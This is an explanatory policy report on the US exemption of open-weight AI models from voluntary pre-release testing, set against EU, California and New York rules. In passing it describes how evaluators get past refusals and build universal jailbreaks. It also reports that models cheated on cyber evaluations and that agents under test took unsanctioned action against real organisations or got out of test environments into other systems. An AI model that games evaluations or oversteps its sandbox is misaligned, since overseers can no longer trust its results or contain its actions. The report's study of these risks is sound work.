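# Do exemptions for open-weight models undermine voluntary frontier AI testing?

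## What is voluntary frontier testing, and what would it mean to undermine it?

In voluntary frontier testing, AI companies let a government body or another outside evaluator examine their most capable models before the public can use them, although no law requires it. The evaluators look mainly for abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. They also check how well the models' safeguards hold. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) both do this work.

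In August 2026 the White House excluded open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, from its voluntary framework. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers models that are closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. Whether the exemption undermines the testing depends partly on how companies behave and partly on what "undermine" means, since the word can refer to at least three different complaints.

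### Weights, and what a developer gives up by publishing them

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that are adjusted during training and determine how the model responds to input. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes them as the result of a very resource-intensive training process. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on data they choose.

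The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on machines it controls and gives users access through an app or a programming interface, while the developer of an open-weight model puts the weights online for anyone to copy. In science and software, "open source" has traditionally meant that the code, data and methods are all public, so that others can reproduce the work. Many AI releases that companies call open source withhold the training data or the full code, so outsiders can run and alter the model but can't reproduce it. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, a 2025 paper, places models on a scale from hosted access, through open weights, to fully open models with public code and training data and no limits on use. It adds that industry developers often use the open-source label even when a licence restricts commercial use.

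For safety, the weights matter more than the label because people need them to repurpose the model. Licence terms are a weak substitute for control. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models ended up in Chinese military use even though the licence prohibited it.

A closed developer can monitor for misuse, screen requests and answers with separate filtering programs (classifiers), ban accounts, fix weaknesses after they are found, and withdraw the model. These measures work only because every request passes through the developer's own service. Publishing a model's weights permanently ends that control because, as UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains, people can keep and redistribute their copies and run them on private systems that nobody monitors. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to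 Global AI Safety*, likewise says there is no "kill switch".

One safeguard, the training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests, is built into the weights. People with access to the weights can often reverse this training easily, and sometimes they don't need to. When UK AISI gave hacking tasks to DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, it occasionally refused, mainly on tasks that involved taking software apart to see how it works, but the testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times. Özcan and colleagues also cite research in which well-meaning fine-tuning weakened a model's safety training, and standard evaluations often failed to detect the change.

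People still have good reasons to want open weights. A hospital or bank can run the model on its own computers without sending data to the developer. Nobody can change or retire the version a business has built on. Some safety research also requires access to the weights. In an industry letter on open weights, Microsoft (2026) also stresses competition and wider access to AI.

### What evaluators do before a release

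Pre-release testing begins when a developer gives the evaluator access to an unreleased model, often a version the public will never see. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from the standards agency that houses CAISI, notes that developers frequently supply models with safeguards reduced or removed. Evaluators want to know what someone could get out of a model if its refusals failed, since a model that refuses to write an attack may still be able to write one.

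Next the evaluators measure the model's abilities. For example, in one published comparison of models' cyber abilities, UK AISI used 70 short tasks in areas such as finding and exploiting software flaws, attacking websites and breaking cryptography. It sorted the tasks by the skill a person would need: 18 for someone technical with little security background, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for practitioners with three to ten years' experience and 8 for experts with more than ten. Each model got five attempts at each task, with a limit on how much text it could process per attempt.

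Short tasks do not test whether a model can carry out an attack from beginning to end, so UK AISI also builds "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks with planted vulnerabilities. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The testers run each model about ten times and record how far it gets. These ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeds on one might still fail against a well-guarded network.

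Besides cyber capabilities, UK AISI tests models' potential for chemical and biological misuse, their ability to act autonomously, their safeguards and their effects on society. Its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* describes studies of how much a model adds to what a bad actor could already do, which is harder to establish than whether the model answers a question correctly. Evaluators test safeguards by attacking them. In February 2026 UK AISI described an automated technique for generating "universal jailbreaks", which are inputs that defeat a model's defences across many different requests. The technique worked against the best-defended systems.

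Finally, the evaluators report back. CAISI's agreements provide for information-sharing, which NIST expects to lead to "voluntary product improvements". By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that pre-release evaluations in Britain have found dozens of vulnerabilities. None of these evaluations certifies that a model is safe. techUK (2024), a British trade association, explained that UK AISI is not a regulator and that its results are meant as early warnings and do not label models "safe" or "unsafe".

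The measurements have known weaknesses. UK AISI found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It also found that a model can show more ability when given more computing power during a test, so a low score may partly reflect a tight limit on computing power. Testing carries risks too. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents that UK AISI was testing took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. A company that hands over a model with its safeguards off is trusting the evaluator to contain it.

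CAISI is part of the Commerce Department and is the AI industry's main contact in the US government for testing. UK AISI was set up in November 2023 and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. A set of private evaluators has grown up around them, including Apollo Research, Faculty and Irregular. Irregular worked with UK AISI on how computing power affects test results.

Developers have fewer ways to act on test results when they publish a model's weights. If evaluators find a flaw in a closed model's safeguards a month after launch, the developer can fix it for every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this after release, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that this irreversibility makes every step before release more important. But the usual fixes are also less useful before release, because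 users can leave out a filter however good it is. A worrying result therefore leaves the developer with fairly drastic choices, such as removing the ability from the model, delaying publication or keeping the weights private.

### What "voluntary" means here

UK AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe it as relying on the goodwill of the leading developers, and changing that would take legislation. Cooperating is partly in companies' own interest, since they get free expert scrutiny. A source familiar with the US discussions told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026) that the American framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", so a company that doesn't want this can decline to take part.

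Events in September 2026 showed how quickly testers can lose access to new models. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved partners on 1 September without first giving it to UK AISI. Journalists reported that the company had declined to submit it (e.g. Ruberry, 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*). Later that month, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until US authorities had examined them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*). Access resumed after 17 days. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, was "very confident" that testing would continue, but warned that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models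 before release*).

So a voluntary regime can fail for reasons unrelated to open weights, and anyone who blames the exemption for a failure has to show that the exemption caused it.

### Three claims inside one word

Critics who say the exemption undermines testing may mean that it leaves a gap in coverage, that it causes a shift towards exempt models, or that it makes the companies still covered cooperate less. Any one of these could be true while the others are false.

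A **coverage gap** means that some risk goes untested because of the exemption, whether or not anyone changes their behaviour. For example, an American company that has always published its weights could release a model that can break into corporate networks, and no outside evaluator would have examined it beforehand because the framework does not cover open-weight models.

Evaluators can download such a model and run their usual tests to show that it is dangerous. It is harder to show that the exemption is the reason nobody tested it sooner. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", open models from the Chinese companies Moonshot and Alibaba. If Moonshot would have ignored an invitation, its models would have gone untested with or without the exemption. The exemption matters more for developers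 who would have agreed to testing. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) found that even companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit their models. If a developer asked for a test and was turned away, that would be very clear evidence of the exemption's effect.

How much the gap matters depends partly on how well developers test their own models and what evaluators already know from closed ones. Some developers run serious tests. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it found that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge. Others do much less, and Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Evaluators may also have learned something from closed models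 of similar ability. In July 2026 UK AISI put the capability lag, the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed one, at four to seven months for cyber skills. Tests of closed models therefore give some warning of what open-weight models will be able to do, but they don't show what a particular open-weight model can do.

The Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* (2026) rejects the whole complaint, arguing that open and closed models have different lifecycles and that treating them identically would produce paperwork without equal protection. This amounts to arguing that the missing test would have been worth little, which may be right, but the test is still missing.

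**Shift** occurs when the exemption leads developers, users or investors to move towards open-weight models. For example, a company that had planned to sell access to a closed model publishes the weights instead to avoid a government review. Banking researchers call this regulatory arbitrage, and climate economists measure a related effect as a leakage rate.

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) identifies a loophole of this kind in the EU's AI Act, where firms could restructure their work as open-source projects to escape duties while withholding documentation or parts of the technology. This possibility is not evidence that firms have done so. It is also unclear whether firms would have more incentive to seek an exemption or to avoid one. Fortune reported the view that exempt companies would gain from fewer obstacles, and the opposite worry that customers would drift towards "government-approved"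 closed models.

Growth in open-weight models after August 2026 would not be enough to show a shift, because they are often cheaper, let firms keep data in-house, and were gaining ground before the exemption existed. The evidence would be stronger if a company that had always kept its best models closed began opening them soon after the rule appeared, particularly if similar companies outside the framework's reach did not. Internal documents or candid interviews could establish the company's motive. For users, the evidence would be customers leaving a closed service over delays or restrictions that testing had caused. For investors, it would be money moving into open-weight developers, some of whom, Hedlin notes, have struggled to raise capital because they give their main product away.

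**Erosion** occurs when companies whose models are still covered stop cooperating because their rivals are exempt. For example, a developer of closed models might tell CAISI that it will no longer hand over models early, since a competitor can publish a comparable model without waiting.

Open refusal to submit models would be the most visible sign that voluntary testing was being undermined, but probably not the first. A company losing patience could stay in the programme but give evaluators less time, or only a version of the model with all its safeguards switched on. Evidence of erosion would therefore include the terms of access, many of which are confidential, as well as the number of models submitted. The evidence would also have to link the change to exempt rivals. If the exemptions were the cause, the companies with the closest open-weight competitors would probably pull back first,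 and complain about those competitors when they did.

Anthropic's reported decision to withhold Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI does not meet that standard. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* could not confirm a reason, and Anthropic had reportedly given similar US organisations access to the model. At about the same time, OpenAI, which competes with the same open-weight developers, let UK AISI test GPT-6 Astra before release.

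## What does the US framework exempt, and how voluntary is it?

President Trump ordered the creation of the US testing framework on 2 June 2026, in Executive Order 14409. The published order does not mention open-weight models. The exemption for them came two months later, in a document that the White House showed to AI companies but did not publish. Nearly everything the public knows about the framework comes from people who spoke to journalists anonymously.

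### The text of the order

The full text of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) is mostly about computer security. Agencies are to make their own systems more secure and form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. They are also to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI tools for cyber defence.

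Section 3, which contains the testing provisions, gave several departments 60 days to build two things. One is a classified benchmarking process that measures models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and sets a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a client note from the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls this a significant institutional choice because it gives an intelligence agency the lead in evaluating commercial AI. The order does not mention CAISI and gives its parent, the Commerce Department, only a consulting role.

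The threshold concerns only hacking ability. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at breaking into networks would fall below it, although CAISI and UK AISI look for both abilities. Because the benchmark is classified, developers can't work out for themselves whether a model qualifies. Another law firm's guide, Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, says developers of models with significant cyber abilities should expect to have to ask whether their models qualify.

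The departments also had to build the voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and the two can choose those partners together. An earlier, unsigned draft set the period at 90 days, according to *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*, an article from IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. The order doesn't define "trusted partners", but their early access is supposed to help secure critical infrastructure, so the aim seems to be to give defenders a head start on attackers.

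In the order, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, though news stories often describe them as a period before public release. The public could therefore wait considerably longer. For example, a developer might give the government a model on 1 March, let selected banks and security firms use it from 31 March, and open it to everyone in May. This sequence suits a closed model, since the developer can widen access gradually and stop if something goes wrong. An open-weight developer could also host its model privately for a while, but couldn't recall the weights once it had released them.

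Section 3 ends with a provision that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing AI models. This protects open and closed developers alike, but it only prevents officials from using Section 3 as the basis for a licensing scheme. Section 5 preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws, and in June the government used one of those powers against Anthropic.

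Because the order defines covered models by ability alone, the NSA could have designated a sufficiently capable open-weight model. The officials who wrote the framework added the condition that a covered model must be closed. They could presumably remove it without a new order or an act of Congress, and a company that objected would have little recourse, since the order creates no rights enforceable in court.

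### The framework shown to companies on 4 August

The departments' deadline was 1 August, and three days later companies went to the White House to review the result. Citing unnamed sources, Forlini (2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies among the attendees in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. It wasn't clear whether they reviewed a final text or a draft.

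Several people briefed on the meetings told Axios that the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. They also said that it had no clear definition of "state-of-the-art" or of a national security risk. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026), a Politico story, reports a similar account from three people familiar with the policy, with both open-source and open-weight models exempt from vetting. Some of the same people may have talked to both outlets, so the two reports may not be independent. Still, no outlet has reported that open models are covered, and the exemption seems fairly well established, though its exact wording is much less certain.

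The wording matters because when the government would normally review a model, before its release, nobody outside the company has the weights, so every model is closed. "Closed-source" must therefore refer to the developer's plans, or the exemption would have no effect before release. If so, the framework needs a way to handle a developer that plans to publish the weights and then changes its mind, or one that sells access for six months and then publishes them. None of the reported terms covers either case.

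In addition to the definition that keeps open models out of the review, Axios's sources described a second provision, which states that nothing in the framework should be read as restricting open models after their release. This gives developers and users some assurance about models already in circulation, but no protection against action under other laws.

The framework covers only models that are also "state-of-the-art", so the exemption may matter less than it appears. Politico reported that open models did not yet match the top American ones, and UK AISI estimated in July that they were four to seven months behind on cyber skills. If "state-of-the-art" means the best few models in the world, most open-weight models would have fallen outside the framework even without the exemption. If it means anything above a fixed level of hacking ability, the best open-weight models will eventually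 reach that level, and only the exemption will keep them out. The order's threshold seems to be a fixed level, while the reported definition seems closer to a ranking.

Accounts of the exemption also differ over whose models it concerns. Politico described vetting aimed at leading US developers and mentioned Chinese companies when explaining the surge in open models. Joseph Hoefer likewise treated the exempt models as Chinese when he told Axios that the framework was never the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen. But Mitchell (2026), in the Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, gave Nvidia as the example of an open-weight developer and noted that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump and two cabinet secretaries the week before. None of these stories reports a clause separating American open models from foreign ones, so the exemption probably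 covers both. In practice it changes more for Nvidia, which came to the meeting, than for Chinese developers that might have ignored an invitation.

Nvidia had also been campaigning for open weights. On 24 July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other signatories had published a letter defending open-weight AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign, so the companies most exposed to the new testing were largely absent from the campaign. Eleven days after Constantin's report, the White House presented a framework that left out open weights. The timing is consistent with successful lobbying, but also with a decision officials made for their own reasons.

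The exemption might not last. Mitchell's sources said officials told companies at the same meeting that they were considering adding open-weight models to the framework. Axios and Politico reported the exclusion without mentioning this. Both accounts can be true, since open-weight models could be excluded now and added later, but a company planning next year's release would want to know how serious the officials were. Some people in the industry complained to Mitchell that they had received little guidance, while others thought this was natural for a framework meant to change with the technology.

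Axios's unnamed sources also described the remaining terms, most of which concern how the government would handle models. During the review, models would be kept in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them and limits on employees' access. Officials from across the administration would take part, with no single office in charge. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their release versions, which would make the results more relevant to what the public gets but leave less time to fix anything. Companies with less advanced systems would probably be left out.

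The White House had no plans to publish any of it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, also a think tank, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. Defenders of the secrecy cited national security and said the document was unfinished. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation filed a freedom-of-information request for a copy, arguing that final agency decisions are public records.

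As far as the public record shows, by early December the White House had not released the text or announced any change to the exemption, and no full copy had leaked. An unannounced change is possible, because officials could revise the confidential document and tell only the participating companies.

### What it costs to be covered

A developer can legally refuse to take part in the framework, but refusing might still have consequences. Ropes & Gray warned in June that the order's review periods and its special tier of trusted partners "could harden into de facto compliance expectations".

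Forlini reports that in June the government placed export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This effectively took both models off the market. Officials then worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the models became available again. The government imposed the controls before the framework existed, using powers that the order had not changed. Anthropic could not decline them the way it could decline a voluntary test.

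The episode shows that the government is able and willing to interrupt the sale of a leading model. Forlini does not describe any refusal by Anthropic, so the episode doesn't show that the government punishes companies for refusing tests. Still, it gave any company with a model of similar ability a reason to find out what officials thought before launch, when an objection would be easier to deal with.

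Officials worked closely with OpenAI before it launched GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and on 21 July Google said it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. These cases are weaker evidence of pressure, because both companies may have welcomed the help and pre-release testing in the US was already well established by then. Forlini thought the framework was probably an attempt to formalise such arrangements. If so, the government was asking the companies that came to the White House in August to sign up for something they were already doing, and it had recently shown that it could take other measures.

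In September the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to put American testers ahead of UK AISI. In October the leaders of a new White House task force warned AI companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the warning concerned companies that were slow to report or fix incidents, and that the task force's first meeting discussed no new laws or rules. So the administration was still avoiding formal requirements while telling companies bluntly what it expected.

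The more pressure the government puts on covered companies to take part in testing, the more an exemption is worth, up to the cost of being tested. A covered company can take part or decline, and will presumably choose whichever costs it less. An exemption saves it that lower cost. Suppose, using invented figures, that a month's delay for testing would cost a developer $100 million in sales and that refusing would cost it $20 million in lost government business. The developer would refuse, and an exemption would be worth $20 million. If refusing cost nothing, an exemption would be worth nothing. If refusing could bring export controls on its main product, the developer would submit to testing, and an exemption would be worth the full $100 million.

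Taking part doesn't always leave a company worse off. Companies get expert scrutiny, some say in who receives early access, and perhaps a lower risk of a surprise like Anthropic's. A developer that sells to government agencies might value these benefits more than it minds the wait. Others could find the restrictions on access burdensome, particularly if "employees" in Axios's account means the developer's own staff, who would then have to work without its newest model during the review.

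The reported protections limit only the framework, so an agency with some other legal power over an exempt developer's model could still try to use that power before the weights go online. Once copies are circulating, doing to an open-weight model what the government did to Mythos 5 would achieve little. Officials therefore have most of their influence over an open-weight model before publication, when the exemption leaves them no routine opportunity to examine it.

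### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a second voluntary arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's preferred term for AI). White House statements in December listed SpaceX in xAI's place. Nvidia and Meta had signed the July letter defending open weights, and OpenAI had published gpt-oss-120b in 2025. The accord therefore brought in companies whose open-weight releases the August framework left out.

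*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight in the accord. Each company is to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator are each to check that the monitoring works. An independent committee of the board is to receive reports from the other three layers and make sure the problems they find are fixed.

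The accord is not legally binding. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Its text mentions that Congress or regulators might eventually write its measures into law, a reference that Basu (2026) considered vague in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord "a start".

The longest published extracts of the accord, in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), do not distinguish between open and closed models. The commitments apply to companies that train and deploy frontier models. On an ordinary reading, if Nvidia trains a frontier model, it should monitor the model for dangerous abilities during training even if it plans to publish the weights, and its auditor should examine whether the monitoring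 works. In this respect the accord covers more than the framework, and it also covers biological and chemical risks, which the order's cyber benchmark leaves out.

But the auditor's job is quite different from pre-release testing. An evaluator such as CAISI tries to get a model to carry out an attack and measures how far the model gets. The accord's auditor assesses whether the company's own controls are "operating as intended", and could do this by reviewing procedures and records without ever testing the model. The reported commitments don't require a company to give its models to the government or to wait for an auditor's findings before publishing weights, so a company could fully comply with the accord and still release an open-weight model that no outsider had tested.

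The controls also fit hosted models better than open-weight ones. Part of the first layer is meant to ensure that companies' models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Mascellino connects this wording to incidents in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got out of test environments and into other systems. In those cases the developer was running the model and could have stopped it. With a published model, the more likely danger is that a stranger downloads it and deliberately uses it to attack someone. For open weights, the promise to monitor "deployment" covers only copies that the company runs. Similarly, the incident-reporting system that the October task force is building should give officials early warning only of hacks and jailbreaks that developers know about.

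The accord came without deadlines, but the companies agreed to some on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, quotes a softer promise from the White House statement, that the companies "will aim to" have a board committee meet by the same date to review their compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet every December deadline before its auditor has audited anything.

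The companies have also promised to monitor their models around "critical areas", a phrase not yet fully defined, according to *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a summary of American reporting by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The definition could matter a good deal for open weights. If it includes what a model could do once someone has removed its safeguards, Nvidia and Meta would have to examine roughly the same things as a government evaluator. If it includes only models getting into systems they shouldn't during the company's own work, publishing the weights would raise no special issue under the accord. The companies are due to set their own minimum standards by the end of January, about two weeks before the task force's 120 days run out.

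## How do other rules treat open-weight models?

Lawmakers can decide which AI models a rule covers by how the developer releases them, the computing power used to train them, the developer's revenue, or what the models can do. The US framework of August 2026 selects models by ability, then exempts those with public weights. The main laws in the EU, California and New York don't exempt the most capable models for having public weights. But they also don't require developers to give every new model to a government tester before release, so a model they cover can still reach the public without an outside test.

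### The EU's relief for open-source models

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2025. It defines these models by the range of tasks they can perform, "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". A company that offers weights as a free download in the course of its business is placing a model on the market, wherever the company is based. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

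Article 53 of the EU AI Act gives providers four main duties: to keep technical documentation for regulators, inform companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Article 53(2) lifts the first two for open-source models. Article 54 also exempts their developers outside the EU from appointing a representative there. The reasoning is that a developer who publishes the weights, the architecture and instructions for use has already been fairly transparent. Weights reveal little about the training data, though, so the other two duties remain.

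This relief covers paperwork, not testing, and ends once a model counts as posing "systemic risk". The July 2026 consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page shows no amendment to the article, although a package called the Digital Omnibus changed other parts of the Act that year.

A model falls into the systemic-risk class if its capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", or if the Commission designates it as equivalent. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has such capabilities. Open-weight models fall on both sides of this threshold. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) and uses 37 billion parameters to process each one. The standard estimate, six times the product of those two numbers, gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold.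 Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ for Llama 3.1 405B, nearly four times the threshold.

Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要* (2026), a Chinese commentary, rightly warns Chinese developers that releasing weights openly won't exempt their frontier models from these duties. But it puts the cut-off at 70 billion parameters, whereas the Act uses a compute threshold. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters in total and still falls below that threshold.

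A provider can contest the presumption, but it has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the European Commission decides. It can't argue that its safeguards make the model safe, only that the model isn't among the most advanced. The Commission doesn't treat "most advanced" as a fixed level, which could help open-weight developers, whose models tend to trail the best closed ones by some months. In principle, a model could avoid the classification because other models had become more advanced, even if it could do everything that had worried regulators a year earlier.

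Article 55 requires providers of models in the class to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft. Providers can run the evaluations themselves. The Commission can demand access to a model, but the Act doesn't require every provider to wait for an official test.

The Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ operations, and the guidelines expect the provider to estimate the total before the main training run begins. The Commission should therefore hear about a very large open-weight model well before anyone can download it, whereas nothing in the reported US framework gives officials such early notice.

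Some of the Article 55 duties fit published weights poorly. A developer can't keep reducing the risks from copies it doesn't control, and it has no reason to guard weights that anyone can download. Under the EU's code of practice, a voluntary document that companies can use to show compliance, signatories have to protect a model's weights only until they publish or delete them. They also don't have to apply these protections to a closed model that is less capable than some model already available for download, so one company's open release can remove this requirement for another company's closed model.

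### Which models qualify as open source in the EU

A model with downloadable weights qualifies for the relief only if its licence lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute it. Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence doesn't qualify if it allows only research, forbids redistribution, or requires separate permission once a product has more than a certain number of users. Meta's Llama 3.1 licence requires that permission above 700 million monthly users, so on the Commission's reading the model wouldn't get the relief even if it posed no systemic risk.

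Developers may restrict dangerous uses if the restrictions are proportionate and don't unfairly single out particular users. They can also check users' identities for safety reasons. They can offer optional paid services, but they can't charge for the model, offer it only on a website that carries advertising, or require users to buy support. Collecting users' personal data in exchange for access normally counts as payment.

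The EU's test is looser than the traditional meaning of "open source" because developers can keep their training data private. But it is stricter than the reported US exemption, which covers open-weight models generally. A company that published weights under a restrictive licence could therefore be exempt from US testing without qualifying for any EU exemption.

Under the guidelines, someone who modifies another provider's model may also become a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, that means more than 10²⁵ operations, far more than it normally takes to remove a model's refusals. Someone could therefore make a model considerably more dangerous without taking on a provider's duties. The European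 Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

### How the EU has enforced the Act since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, obtain access to a model for evaluation and order a provider to reduce risks. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Models on the market before August 2025, including some open-weight models, have until August 2027 to comply.

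The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission could order the developer of an open-weight model to stop distributing it in Europe, but the copies people had already made would keep working.

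By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the EU's AI Act covers models that escape from a test environment. This matters for open-weight models too, because regulators can do most about them before the weights are published. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may cover even models a company never releases to the public.

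We can infer little from these early cases about how the Commission would treat a developer that publishes its weights, particularly one with no staff or sales in Europe. The Commission also has limited capacity. McNeil (2026) put its new enforcement team at 38 people. A report by the group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

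### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. That total includes the developer's own later fine-tuning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliated companies, have further duties.

SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. It defines deploying a model as making it available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which includes publishing the weights. Every covered developer must publish a report on a new model's intended uses and restrictions by the time it deploys the model. Large developers must also include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators took part. They must also publish and follow a general safety framework.

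The rules work differently for open-weight models after release. The framework has to explain how the developer secures its unreleased weights, so that requirement no longer applies to a model once its weights are public. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, but they may never hear about an incident involving a copy on someone else's computer. Members of the public can also report incidents, which helps a little. A person who fine-tunes a downloaded model becomes a covered developer only if they use enough computing power themselves to reach the threshold.

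SB 53 carries penalties of up to $1 million (Mills, 2026, *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*). But it lets large developers decide how to use outside evaluators, as long as they explain their approach, and it doesn't require a government test. A developer could comply fully and still publish a model that no outsider had examined.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments in 2026, it closely resembles SB 53, with the same 10²⁶ and $500 million thresholds, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It doesn't exempt open weights either. The version passed in June 2025 would have affected open releases more, because it prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A closed developer might have met that standard with filters and account bans, which an open-weight developer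 can't rely on. The 2026 amendments removed the prohibition. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### SB 1047 and the problem of modified copies

In 2024, California considered a tougher law, SB 1047, which would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent these models and their derivatives from posing an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm. Derivatives included copies that other people had fine-tuned. If the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, whoever did it would have become responsible for the result. Otherwise, the original developer would have remained responsible.

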